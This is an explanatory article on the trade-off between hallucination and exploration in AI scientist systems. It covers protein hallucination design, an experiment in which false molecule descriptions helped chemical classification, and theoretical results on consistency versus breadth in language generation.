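# Should AI scientist systems be tuned to hallucinate or explore? Discovery against reliability

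## What AI scientist systems do, and what hallucination and exploration mean

An AI scientist system is software built around a language model that proposes research ideas, tests them and writes up the results, with varying amounts of human help. The model supplies the ideas and most of the prose, while other programs search the literature, run code or operate laboratory equipment. Like the language models they are built on, these systems sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, and developers work hard to suppress them. Some researchers suspect that this work hinders science, because a model that never strays from established knowledge may also stop producing the unusual ideas that lead to discoveries. Others reply that a false statement and an untested idea are different things, so a system could make fewer false statements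 and still propose more untested ideas.

An invented case shows what the disagreement is about. A research assistant of this kind, working on liver scarring, links a common blood-pressure drug to a protein that nobody has connected with it. The link can appear in its output in three forms:

- As a hallucination: "The drug blocks the protein, as a 2019 binding study showed," with a citation to a paper that does not exist.
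- As a conjecture: "The drug might block the protein, because its shape resembles that of a known blocker. No one has tested this. A binding assay would settle it."
- As a finding: "In our binding assay the drug cut the protein's activity by 60 percent against an untreated control, in three repeats out of three."

All three versions involve the same drug, the same protein and an equally unusual idea. They differ only in what supports the claim and how it is presented. If a laboratory later finds that the drug does block the protein, the claim in the hallucinated version was true, but it was still a hallucination because nothing supported it and the assistant made up the 2019 study. If the assay shows that the drug doesn't block the protein, the conjecture was wrong but misled nobody. A chemist who reads the conjecture knows to run the assay, while one who believes the invented citation may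 skip it.

### The working loop

Most AI scientist systems repeat four steps: propose, select, test and report. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a current example, a group of agents (programs in which a language model chooses the next action) that develops hypotheses toward a goal set by a scientist. A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature and from data, and a proximity agent maps which of them are similar, to keep the collection varied. A reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in simulated debates and scores them with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a win over a strong opponent counts for more. An evolution agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses, and a meta-review agent writes the final proposal for the scientist. Most of the system's computation goes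 into verification, including checking claims against publications and databases.

Checks of that kind cover only what has been written down, and there may be nothing written about a new use of an old drug. People do the laboratory testing. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist proposed drug candidates and combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and that the treatments looked potentially beneficial in experiments on cell lines. They would still need preclinical and clinical trials, and whether they help patients is not yet known.

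AI scientist systems differ in what people give them at the start and in what decides whether an idea passes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares systems on both, going back to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s.

| System | People supplied | System did | What checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (2004–2009) | Logical model of yeast, assays, hardware, search space | Generated hypotheses, chose and ran experiments | Automated assays, human interpretation |
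| The AI Scientist (2024–2025) | Templates or a topic, computing | Ideas, code, experiments, paper, review | A model as reviewer, workshop reviewers |
| Co-Scientist and a FutureHouse system (2026) | Research goal | Ranked hypotheses | Human laboratory experiments |

The AI Scientist works on machine learning, where experiments run on computers, so it can complete the research loop without a laboratory. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), it builds up an archive of research ideas, discards those too close to the existing literature, runs experiments while keeping notes in the style of a lab journal, writes a conference-style paper and passes it to an automated reviewer. A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has completed the loop with physical experiments. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik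 (2026) reports that the group gave its system the yeast genome, yeast metabolism and earlier studies, and connected language models and automated reasoning to a laboratory robot called Eve. The system picks a question, recommends an experiment, evaluates the outcome and revises its hypotheses.

Each round of work builds on the results of earlier rounds. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that keeps a "memory report" in plain language, updates it every round and generates new hypotheses from it. A hallucinated result in such a report can become a premise for later hypotheses. The system also has a review agent that periodically criticises the work, and audit agents that let a scientist verify intermediate claims.

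By late 2026, an AI scientist system can choose its own question and produce a finished paper with no human research input. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five consecutive such runs on a laptop, and AI reviewers placed the resulting papers at or near the level of a scientific workshop. Results were worse in a stricter test. *Into the Unknown* (2026) collected 15 open problems from ten scientists with present or past ties to US national laboratories and asked nine agents to write a follow-up to a recent paper on each, which produced 135 papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that 21 of them passed the first of three gates, research integrity, which includes whether the reported numbers trace back to recorded outputs. None passed all three. The gates are strict, since one failed item fails the whole gate, and the tasks differ from those in the laptop runs.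 But the AI reviewers of the laptop papers saw only the papers, so they could not check the reported numbers against the logs.

A finished manuscript is weak evidence of a discovery because it may rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, a hallucinated citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Research Agents*). *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) credits several systems with findings that laboratories confirmed, but describes the full path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal.

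### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. After "The drug blocks the", a model might give 40 percent to "enzyme", 30 percent to "receptor" and 10 percent to "channel", with the remainder spread thinly over thousands of others. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

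P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. The product shrinks fast. Twenty tokens at 90 percent each come to about 12 percent, so repeated runs soon diverge even when one token dominates at every position.

Training on text sets these probabilities, and later training on examples, human preferences or rewards shifts them. They measure how likely each token is to come next, not whether the finished sentence is true. After a confident claim in the style of a journal article, a surname and a year are likely to come next whether or not such a paper exists. The invented 2019 binding study could arise this way.

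Randomness in drawing tokens is therefore separate from falsehood. Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. Communications of the ACM's *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity* points out that a model can hallucinate even at low temperature if the wrong tokens have the higher probability. If a model gives the name of the wrong protein a probability of 70 percent, software that always takes the most probable token will print the same false sentence on every run.

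### Terms that people often confuse

Hallucination has more than one technical meaning, and the choice affects the whole argument. One definition makes it a departure from the training data. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, discusses a version by Aithal and colleagues for diffusion models, which generate images or molecular structures by removing noise step by step. An output x counts as a hallucination when the model's estimated probability density q(x) is no higher than a small threshold ε:

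H = { x : q(x) ≤ ε }

Aithal and colleagues tested a filter based on this principle on artificial data whose rules they fully knew. It removed 95 percent of the hallucinated samples and kept the great majority of the legitimate ones. Rathkopf objects that in real research, scientists don't have a complete set of rules to check against. An output that falls between known patterns may be a mistake, or it may be structure that the training data never made explicit. Under the density definition, every genuine discovery would count as a hallucination, and the filter would remove nearly all of them.

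Rathkopf's remedy is to judge outputs against the world instead of the training data, and to reserve the alarm for "corrosive" hallucinations: misrepresentations that change what researchers conclude, that are not deliberate simplifications, and that arise under conditions nobody can predict. Interpretation matters too. A generated picture of a cat misleads someone who takes it for a photograph of a particular animal, and informs someone who wants to know what cats look like. For text from a research assistant, a plainer definition in the same spirit will do. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, and a conjecture is an untested idea presented as untested. The link between the blood-pressure drug and the scarring protein may be wildly improbable given the training data, and it is still no hallucination if the assistant labels it properly. (Protein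 designers use "hallucination" in another sense, for a way of generating new proteins on purpose.)

Reliability is how often what a system reports as established is true:

reliability = true statements reported as established ÷ all statements reported as established

Reliability is the share of reported findings that are true, so conjectures don't count toward it. If a system reports ten findings, nine of them true, and lists a hundred conjectures, five of them right, its reliability is 90 percent. If it presents the same conjectures as facts, its reliability drops to 14 out of 110, or about 13 percent. Reliability also doesn't measure discovery, since a system that only repeats textbook facts can score 100 percent without discovering anything.

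Exploration means spending effort on options whose value is uncertain instead of on the best option known so far. A laboratory with money for ten assays might run eight on close relatives of a drug that already works and two on the blood-pressure drug. It can decide to spend the money this way without anyone claiming that the blood-pressure drug works.

Novelty is how much an idea differs from what is already known or published, which The AI Scientist assesses by filtering ideas against the literature. Diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from each other, and Co-Scientist's proximity agent handles this. Claims of novelty deserve some suspicion because only 38 percent of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined had any reported method for verifying novelty.

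None of these properties guarantees another. A program that picks a drug and a protein at random from a pharmacology textbook will sometimes return aspirin and cyclooxygenase, the enzyme aspirin is known to block, so its output is random but not novel. Most of the other pairs will appear in no publication, but in nearly all of them the drug will have no effect on the protein, so the idea is novel but false. Twenty proposals for treating liver scarring can be diverse, each addressing a different biological pathway, but still conventional because they all come from review articles. If the blood-pressure drug blocks its protein only at a lethal dose, the finding is true and even new, but it is useless as a treatment.

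A dispute in September 2026 depended on distinctions of this sort. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic announced that, after 21 hours, 950 agents running its Claude model had found a previously undescribed pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. The company compared it to the pattern that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Critics pointed to earlier work and said the company had exaggerated, and one biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. These criticisms could be right even if the pattern is real.

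### Two claims to test

One claim in the debate is that fewer errors mean fewer discoveries. The intuition behind it, which Rathkopf describes without accepting that dangerous hallucinations are inevitable, is that a model held strictly to its training data may be reliable but cannot offer new insights, while a model free to extrapolate will also fabricate. How much support the claim needs depends on what counts as an error. If failed conjectures count, the claim is close to obvious, because a laboratory that tests only ideas it is sure of will seldom be surprised. If the errors are hallucinations, the claim needs an explanation of why training or filtering that removes false statements should also remove unusual ideas.

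Wrong conjectures also cause problems. The philosopher Eamon Duede treats AI as a tool for discovery that narrows the field of hypotheses, with scientists waiting for experiments before believing any of them. On that view, errors at the proposal stage matter little. Rathkopf answers that scientists already rely on model outputs before any test, such as when deciding which experiments to run, so the quality of the proposals matters from the start.

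More randomness doesn't necessarily produce more discoveries, because a discovery has to be true as well as new. Randomness can help with novelty, since a system that always writes its most probable sentence will keep returning to the same few ideas. But suppose that at a low-randomness setting, 10 of 100 proposals are novel and one in five of those is true. If the laboratory tests all 10, it makes two discoveries. A more random setting might yield 30 novel proposals, of which one in fifteen is true. That also gives two discoveries, but the laboratory has to pay for three times as many tests of novel ideas.

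## Invented proteins and the argument that hallucination helps science

Several scientists say hallucination has helped them make discoveries. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, calls AI's inventions central to "making proteins from scratch." *How Hallucinatory A.I. Helps Science Dream Up Big Breakthroughs* (Broad, 2024) reports Baker's estimate that his lab has designed ten million proteins that don't occur in nature. James Collins, a bioengineer at MIT who looks for new antibiotics, told Broad, "We're asking the models to come up with completely new molecules." Amy McGovern, a meteorologist and computer scientist who directs a federal AI institute, said hallucination is "actually giving scientists new ideas." Researchers in her field use AI to generate thousands of slightly different forecasts, and the variations can reveal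 unexpected causes of a deadly heat wave.

Their strongest argument is that a model can't help with discovery unless it produces things that weren't in its training data. Proteins are chains of amino acids. Nature commonly uses 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, while a model might train on a few hundred thousand examples. Rathkopf uses these figures to explain why hallucinations are hard to avoid, since almost everything a model could propose lies where there is little data to guide it. But any new protein lies there too. If a model invents facts and proteins by the same kind of extrapolation, then suppressing invented facts might also suppress new proteins.

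Other researchers doing similar work reject the word "hallucination". Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, dislikes it, and her team left it out of a paper on a catheter they designed with AI. Their model generated thousands of shapes for the inner wall, and the best one has sawtooth spikes that keep bacteria from swimming up into the patient. According to Broad, scientists who avoid the term regard such outputs as early conjectures that might prove true, whereas a hallucination is an illusion. The word also suggests psychedelic drugs and the false statements of chatbots. Rathkopf finds it misleading because these models don't perceive anything, but he keeps it because it is already widely used.

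### How protein hallucination works

The protein designers took the word from image software. Google's DeepDream starts with a network that recognises faces, for example, and alters an arbitrary picture until the network detects a face more strongly. People call the results hallucinations because they show no actual person. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, a paper from Baker's lab, applied the same trick to trRosetta, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The procedure runs as follows:

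1. A program writes a random chain of 100 amino acids.
2. trRosetta predicts how far apart each pair of amino acids will lie once the chain folds, and at what angles. Random chains almost never fold into a definite shape, so the prediction is blurry, with many distances about equally likely.
3. The program swaps one amino acid, at a random position, for another, and trRosetta predicts again.
4. The program keeps the change if the prediction has become sharper. If it has become blurrier, the program usually undoes the change.
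5. The cycle of mutation, prediction and decision repeats 40,000 times.
6. The researchers turn the final prediction into a three-dimensional model, choose the most promising designs and make them in bacteria.

The score that decides whether a mutation stays has two parts:

F = D(P ‖ Q) − D(f ‖ g)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P / Q). P is trRosetta's prediction for the current chain. Q is a generic prediction from a second network that receives no information about which amino acids the chain contains. A large difference between them means that this particular sequence points to a particular shape. The other term compares the chain's mix of amino acids, f, with the mix g in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures, and lowers the score of chains with an odd composition.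 The program then accepts a mutation with probability

A = min[1, exp((F_new − F_old) / T)]

Improvements always pass. At the starting value T = 0.1, a mutation that lowers the score by 0.05 passes 61 percent of the time. T halves every 5,000 steps, so after 20,000 steps the same mutation passes about once in 3,000 tries. The early tolerance keeps the search from settling on the first mediocre chain. (T is also known as a temperature, but here it controls which mutations survive and has nothing to do with drawing words.)

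Anishchenko and colleagues ran the search 2,000 times, each time starting from a different random chain. They grouped the results by shape and took the best-scoring designs from the larger groups. They then inspected 297 of these by eye and discarded those with internal holes, badly formed parts or large water-repelling patches on the surface.

| Stage | Number of designs |
|---|---|
| Produced by the search | 2,000 |
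| Chosen for the laboratory | 129 |
| Physics simulation arrived at a similar shape | 82 of the 129 |
| Formed single molecules or small clusters with the expected type of fold | 27 of the 129 |
| Full structure solved | 3 |

The simulation used Rosetta, an older program based on the physics of folding, which had played no part in generating or choosing the designs. The main evidence that the 27 successes folded was how they absorbed polarised light, which shows a protein's overall content of helices and sheets but not where its atoms are. The three solved structures are much stronger evidence. They differed from the models on average by about 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 ångströms (a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long). The team obtained the third structure only after replacing some water-repelling amino acids on the protein's surface.

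Many of the other designs clumped together. Anishchenko and colleagues think this happened because trRosetta had trained on natural proteins that attach to partners, so its designs had similar sticky surfaces. Broad's article mentions the 129 proteins but not that only 27 behaved well, which makes the method look more dependable than it was.

Later versions did better. *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) describes proteins designed to join into symmetrical groups. Seven crystal structures differed from the design models by a median of only 0.6 ångströms. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* reports about 28,000 designs, 74 percent of which passed computer tests for folding. An earlier protocol based on Rosetta had a success rate of 0.39 percent on a simpler problem.

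Protein designers, who use "hallucination" as the name of one design technique, have since moved to other methods. *Scaffolding protein functional sites using deep learning* introduced "inpainting," in which a network receives the working part of a protein, such as the site where an enzyme acts, and fills in the rest in a single pass. Baker's lab has also adopted diffusion, and by December 2024 Baker preferred it to hallucination. He told Broad, "It's much faster and the success rate is higher."

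### Did errors produce the discoveries?

The proteins were new, with no close relatives to their sequences in the databases, although their shapes resembled those of known proteins more than their sequences did. Collins's lab went further and screened out any candidate that resembled an existing antibiotic.

It is much less clear that errors contributed to the novelty. The protein search kept moving toward chains for which trRosetta made confident predictions. The resulting proteins were more regular than natural ones, with longer helices and shorter loops, and they resembled the idealised proteins experts had designed by other means. Under the density definition, an output is a hallucination when the model gives it a low probability. Protein hallucination does nearly the reverse, since it looks for the sequences the predictor rates most highly.

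The only designs among the 129 that could be called errors are the 102 that failed in the laboratory, and none of those gave the team a usable protein. Searching for high scores can create such errors. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* warns that the method may generate "adversarial" sequences, which score well with the predictor but don't fold or bind as predicted. Drug designers have a similar problem. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization*, a review, notes that unconstrained generators produce molecules that score well but are impractical or impossible to make.

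Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the science division at Google DeepMind, gave Broad another example, a move that DeepMind's Go program made against a champion in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. The move was surprising, but it wasn't a false claim, and playing out the rest of the game tested it.

Experiments also had a large part in the successes. In Bayern Innovativ's *Can generative AI change the future of antibiotics research?* (2026), Collins described how his lab measured the effect of about 39,000 compounds on bacterial growth and trained a network to predict that effect from a molecule's structure. The lab then generated millions of candidates and ranked them by predicted activity, toxicity and ease of manufacture. MIT's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (2025) describes a project in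 which the team designed more than 36 million compounds. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had 24 of them made, and that seven killed bacteria or stopped their growth. Two of the seven went on to animal studies. The team did not claim that the 36 million designs were antibiotics. Evolutionary program search works in much the same way, except that a program scores each candidate instead of a laboratory testing it.

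The scientists' own records are also evidence against reading their praise as a defence of chatbot errors. Baker's lab made its first entirely new protein in 2003, long before protein hallucination existed, so the technique sped up a kind of work that was already possible. Borfitz (2024), in *AI Could Assist in the Quest for New Antibiotics*, reports that Collins was "not exactly bullish" on language models in chemistry, although he expected generative AI to play a big role in designing compounds.

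### Discovery, justification and AlphaFold's confidence scores

Philosophers of science distinguish between discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, and justification, the reasons to believe it. Karl Popper held in 1959 that only justification is open to rational analysis, because discovery depends on intuition and creativity. On this view, it doesn't matter that a protein design began as a random string, as long as nobody accepts the design until a laboratory has made the protein. Eamon Duede takes the same view of AI as a tool for discovery.

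Rathkopf replies that the two are hard to separate in practice. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, won support because its developers had shown that its predictions were reliable before anyone tested them on a large scale. GenCast, an AI weather model, feeds a forecasting service for backcountry skiers, who have to decide whether to go out before they can see if the forecast was right. The protein work also supports Rathkopf. A random chain has almost no chance of folding, but about one in five of the designs that Anishchenko and colleagues selected did. A high score and a careful look at the model therefore gave the lab some reason to expect success, and without it the lab would have had little cause to pay for 129 genes.

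Scientists who rely on outputs before testing them need to know which ones to trust. AlphaFold 3 builds structures by diffusion, and its developers warned that it may invent plausible structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. In response, they penalised physically impossible results, such as overlapping atoms, during training. They also gave each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score, called pLDDT. One part of the network learns to produce this score from proteins with known structures, by estimating how far the predicted distances between atoms will be from the measured ones. It can then make the same estimate for a protein that nobody has measured. AlphaFold draws low-confidence regions as loose strands, so a biologist can see at a glance which parts not to interpret.

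Rathkopf argues that such scores make the errors manageable, though they don't eliminate them, because they show where errors are likely. The scores also leave room for novelty, since an unusual structure can still get a high pLDDT, whereas a filter based on the density definition discards whatever is far from the training data. Rathkopf's reason for trusting the scores, even for a structure the model has just invented, is that later experiments have tended to confirm predictions with high scores.

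That record mostly concerns proteins that nobody chose for their scores. A design program that searches thousands of sequences for high confidence will also find some for which the predictor gives a wrong structure a high score. A high score is therefore weaker evidence for a designed protein than for a natural one. Designers also need a check that the search did not optimise for, which is why the Rosetta simulations and the work in bacteria mattered.

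### What carries over to an invented citation

A hallucinated protein sequence differs from a chatbot's falsehood because it is a plan that a laboratory can carry out, by ordering the gene and putting it into bacteria to obtain a protein that didn't exist before. The research assistant's invented 2019 binding study can't be made real, and a reader who looks for the paper and can't find it learns nothing about the drug. News coverage often treats the two kinds of hallucination as the same thing. Smith (2024), in *Scientist says the one thing everyone hates about AI...*, defines hallucination as made-up information that looks factual and then gives Baker's proteins as an example of its benefits.

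The link between the drug and the protein may still be worth testing even though the citation is fake. Part of the scientists' argument does apply to language models, because ideas that go beyond the training data can be valuable when people label them as untested and then test them. Protein design can't show whether training a language model to stop inventing citations would also make it propose fewer such links, because a network like trRosetta makes no statements about the literature.

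### An experiment with false descriptions of molecules

One experiment did use false text from language models. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models molecules in SMILES notation, which spells out atoms and bonds as a line of characters, and asked for a plain-language description of each. They then added the description to a yes-or-no question about the same molecule, such as whether it stops HIV from replicating. Five datasets covered HIV, entry into the brain, side effects, damage to the cell's energy supply, and failure in clinical trials because of toxicity. For comparison, the models also answered the questions when given the SMILES string alone and when given accurate facts from PubChem, a public chemistry database.

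Yuan and colleagues scored the answers by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" molecule above a randomly chosen "no" molecule. Guessing gives 50 percent. Some of the gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B went from 41.7 to 57.5 percent with descriptions that another model, Llama-3-8B, had written. Falcon3-Mamba-7B reached 53.7 percent with descriptions from GPT-4o, well above its 45.5 percent with PubChem facts. The picture is more mixed when each model reads its own descriptions:

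| Model | SMILES alone (%) | With its own description (%) | With PubChem facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 46.6 | 64.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 53.6 | 62.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 47.6 | 45.5 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 46.0 | 54.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 51.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 55.3 | 56.1 |

Only three of the seven improved, and all three had scored below 50 percent without a description. The pattern was similar when the models read one another's text. The four that started below chance scored higher than with the SMILES string alone in 21 of 28 combinations of reader and writer, compared with only two of 21 for the three that started above chance. A score below 50 percent means that a model's answers lean the wrong way, so almost any text that disturbs them could push the score back toward 50. This may explain much of the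 improvement, but it can't easily explain all of it, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 60.1 percent with descriptions from GPT-3.5.

Falsehood does not seem to be what helped, either. Six of the seven models had a higher average score with accurate PubChem facts than with any set of generated descriptions, even though PubChem covered only 88 percent of the molecules. Descriptions by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B also had almost the same factual consistency score, about 8 percent, yet GPT-4o's raised the average across the seven models by 4.1 points while Llama-3.1-8B's lowered it slightly. The consistency score is itself only a rough guide to falsehood, because it measures agreement with descriptions that another model, MolT5, generated.

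Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong descriptions work as imagined alternatives that help a model see patterns. They examined 18,872 cases in which a description led Falcon3-Mamba-7B to a correct answer with more confidence than any baseline, and 85 percent of the helpful hallucinations misdescribed the molecule's structure. That figure is hard to interpret without the share among unhelpful descriptions, which may be just as high. The experiment also can't separate the effect of false content from that of extra text, because it tested neither irrelevant text of the same length nor the same descriptions with their errors corrected. Some of the test sets were also small. The one on clinical trials had 148 molecules, only 11 of which had failed because of toxicity.

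## Proofs that avoiding every error can cost breadth

Several groups of computer scientists have used proofs to study simplified settings where every output of a model is either valid or invalid. They ask whether a model that has stopped producing invalid outputs can still produce all the valid ones. In many cases it can't if it learns only from valid examples.

### Language generation in the limit

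*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets the problem up as a game between an opponent and a generator. Both have a list of candidate sets, each containing infinitely many strings, which can be sentences, programs or numbers. The opponent secretly picks one of the sets and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the generator must output a string that it hasn't yet seen and that belongs to the hidden set. It can check whether a string belongs to any particular candidate set, but it is never told whether its outputs were valid. It succeeds "in the limit" if, from some step onward, all its outputs are valid.

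Researchers call a generator consistent if it produces no invalid strings, at least from some point on. A generator has breadth if it could produce any valid string it hasn't yet seen. Breadth depends on everything a generator could output at a given step, so it applies to generators that choose outputs at random, as language models do.

Suppose the list has two candidates, all even numbers and all multiples of 4, and the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12. A generator can safely output 16, which is in both sets, but 6 would be an error if the hidden set is the multiples of 4. To stay safe, the generator must withhold 6, 10 and 14, even though all three are valid if the hidden set is the even numbers. More examples may not help soon, because the opponent can show a thousand multiples of 4 before the first 6.

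With only two candidates, a cautious generator can eventually solve the problem by waiting. If the hidden set is the even numbers, a number that isn't a multiple of 4, such as 6, must appear, and the generator can then widen its range. If the hidden set is the multiples of 4, no such number will appear, and the generator misses nothing by staying cautious.

Infinite lists are harder. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that for many of them no program can reliably work out which set is hidden, and Dana Angluin later characterised the few for which one can. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can still generate valid strings for every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered first, second, third and so on. One of their examples uses arithmetic progressions, such as 2, 5, 8, 11. Every upward progression that contains 5 and 8 also contains 11, 14 and 17, so a generator that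 has received 5 and 8 can safely output those numbers without working out where the progression starts or whether its step is 3 or 1.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm favours narrow candidates. It keeps a candidate only if it fits the examples and is a subset of every earlier candidate that fits. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the hidden set eventually appears in the resulting nested sequence, and that every candidate after it is a subset of it. The algorithm generates from the last candidate it has reached, so its outputs are valid once the hidden set has appeared. Generating from the first candidate that fits the examples can instead produce errors forever. If the even numbers come first on the list and the hidden set is the multiples of 4, every example fits the even numbers, so the generator may keep producing even numbers that are not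 multiples of 4.

They may also come from an ever smaller share of the hidden set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early errors to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which an image generator, for example, keeps producing the same few kinds of picture. They left open whether every consistent generator must become narrower in this way, a question that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also addresses.

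### When consistency and breadth conflict

A longer version of the toy list shows how the conflict arises. Its sets are all even numbers, the multiples of 4, the multiples of 4 together with 2, the multiples of 4 together with 2 and 6, and so on, adding one more of the missing even numbers each time. The opponent first shows only multiples of 4. A generator with both consistency and breadth must eventually settle on exactly the multiples of 4, since they may be the hidden set. The opponent then shows 2 and waits until the generator settles on the multiples of 4 together with 2. The opponent shows 6 next and continues in the same way.

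Every even number appears over the whole game, so the hidden set was all the even numbers. But the generator returned to a smaller range infinitely many times, so it never permanently achieved breadth. A generator that outputs only multiples of 4 would make no errors against any candidate on this list, but it would miss half of the hidden set if that set is all the even numbers.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved more generally that if no program can identify the hidden set from valid examples alone, no generator in a large class can have both consistency and breadth. In their main setting, the examples are drawn at random from a distribution that gives every member of the hidden set some chance of appearing. They also proved the result for examples whose order is chosen by an opponent. The class contains every generator for which some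 procedure can decide whether it could output a given string, including all generators that write one token at a time. For a language model, the procedure multiplies the probabilities of the string's tokens and checks whether the product is above zero.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a generator has both properties. After enough examples, the strings it could output, together with those already shown, are exactly the hidden set.
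2. Go through all strings in order and work out whether each one belongs to this combined collection. The answers label every string as valid or invalid.
3. Pick the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate before the hidden set disagrees somewhere, so this choice eventually settles on the hidden set.
4. The procedure has now identified the hidden set, which Gold and Angluin showed to be impossible for such a list. The generator therefore can't exist.

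Dropping breadth makes the task much easier. Kalavasis and colleagues show that for any countable list, a generator can become consistent, with a chance of error that falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. Allowing a generator to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't make breadth achievable alongside consistency, at least if its range of outputs must eventually stop changing. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later constructed a list for which no generator of any kind achieves both consistency and breadth, which makes the restriction on outputs less important.

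A generator can still cover a large part of the hidden set. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found one that eventually stops making errors and still produces half of the valid strings, counted along a fixed order. Half is the most anyone can guarantee, because the opponent can reveal the other half first. Avoiding errors therefore conflicts with complete coverage, but a developer who wanted many valid ideas, not all of them, could still have a consistent generator if time were no concern.

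### What negative examples change

The conflict disappears when the generator also receives negative examples, strings known to be invalid. Gold had already shown that a program given correctly labeled valid and invalid strings can eventually identify the hidden set from any countable list of candidates. It chooses the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Kalavasis and colleagues use this method to build a generator with both consistency and breadth, and its chance of failure again falls exponentially with the number of examples.

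In the toy case, the single label "6 is invalid" rules out the even numbers, and "6 is valid" would rule out the multiples of 4. No number of examples that are multiples of 4 could rule out the even numbers, because every multiple of 4 is even. Kalavasis and colleagues read their result as support for post-training with human feedback, in which people mark some of a model's answers as wrong.

A system that can test its guesses has another source of such labels. If the research assistant proposes that the blood-pressure drug blocks the scarring protein, a binding assay can show whether it does, and either result narrows the possibilities. The 102 protein designs that failed in Baker's laboratory are negative examples if a later model learns from them. But the system has to propose things that may be wrong to get these labels, so a rule against ever offering 6 would also prevent the test that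 could settle the question.

Laboratories are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Gold's method requires that every string eventually be labeled, but a laboratory can test only a small part of what a model might propose. The labels must also be correct. If the hidden set were the multiples of 4 and an assay wrongly accepted 6, the program would discard the correct candidate and never return to it.

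### Rare errors when outputs have deadlines

Kleinberg and Wei's generator may take a very long time to produce its half of the valid strings. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) add deadlines. They rank all strings by preference, for instance with shorter programs or simpler proofs first, and give the i-th valid string a deadline D(i). A string counts only if the generator produces it by its deadline. With D(i) = i², the tenth valid string is due by step 100 and the thousandth by step one million.

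Deadlines make some errors necessary. Each row below gives the share of valid strings that a generator can guarantee to produce on time, regardless of the list or what the opponent does.

| Deadline for the i-th valid string | Errors permitted | Guaranteed share on time |
|---|---|---|
| None | None after some point | 1/2 |
| Any deadline at all | None after some point | 0 |
| Proportional to i | A share that shrinks to zero | 0 |
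| Growing faster than i, such as i² | A share that shrinks to zero slowly enough | 1/2 |

The zeros come from lists on which the smaller sets are thin parts of a larger one. One such list contains the set of all whole numbers and a series of smaller sets, each made up of the powers of 2 and the first few whole numbers, with a few more whole numbers added each time. Only ten of the first thousand whole numbers are powers of 2. The opponent shows only members of one thin set for a very long time. That set might be the hidden one, so a generator that must rarely err has to stick to it almost entirely. If the hidden set is instead all whole numbers, most deadlines have passed by the time the opponent reveals more.

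Ganju and colleagues calculate how many errors it takes to avoid this. Let D⁻¹(t) be, roughly, the number of strings due by step t. The threshold for the share of errors among the first t outputs is

D⁻¹(t) / t

If the share of errors becomes negligible compared with this threshold, the guarantee is zero. If that share shrinks somewhat more slowly than the threshold, the generator can guarantee one half. For D(i) = i², a thousand strings are due by step one million, so the threshold is 0.1 percent. By step 100 million, it is 0.01 percent. These thresholds describe how the error rate must shrink over a long run, so they don't give a target rate for a real system.

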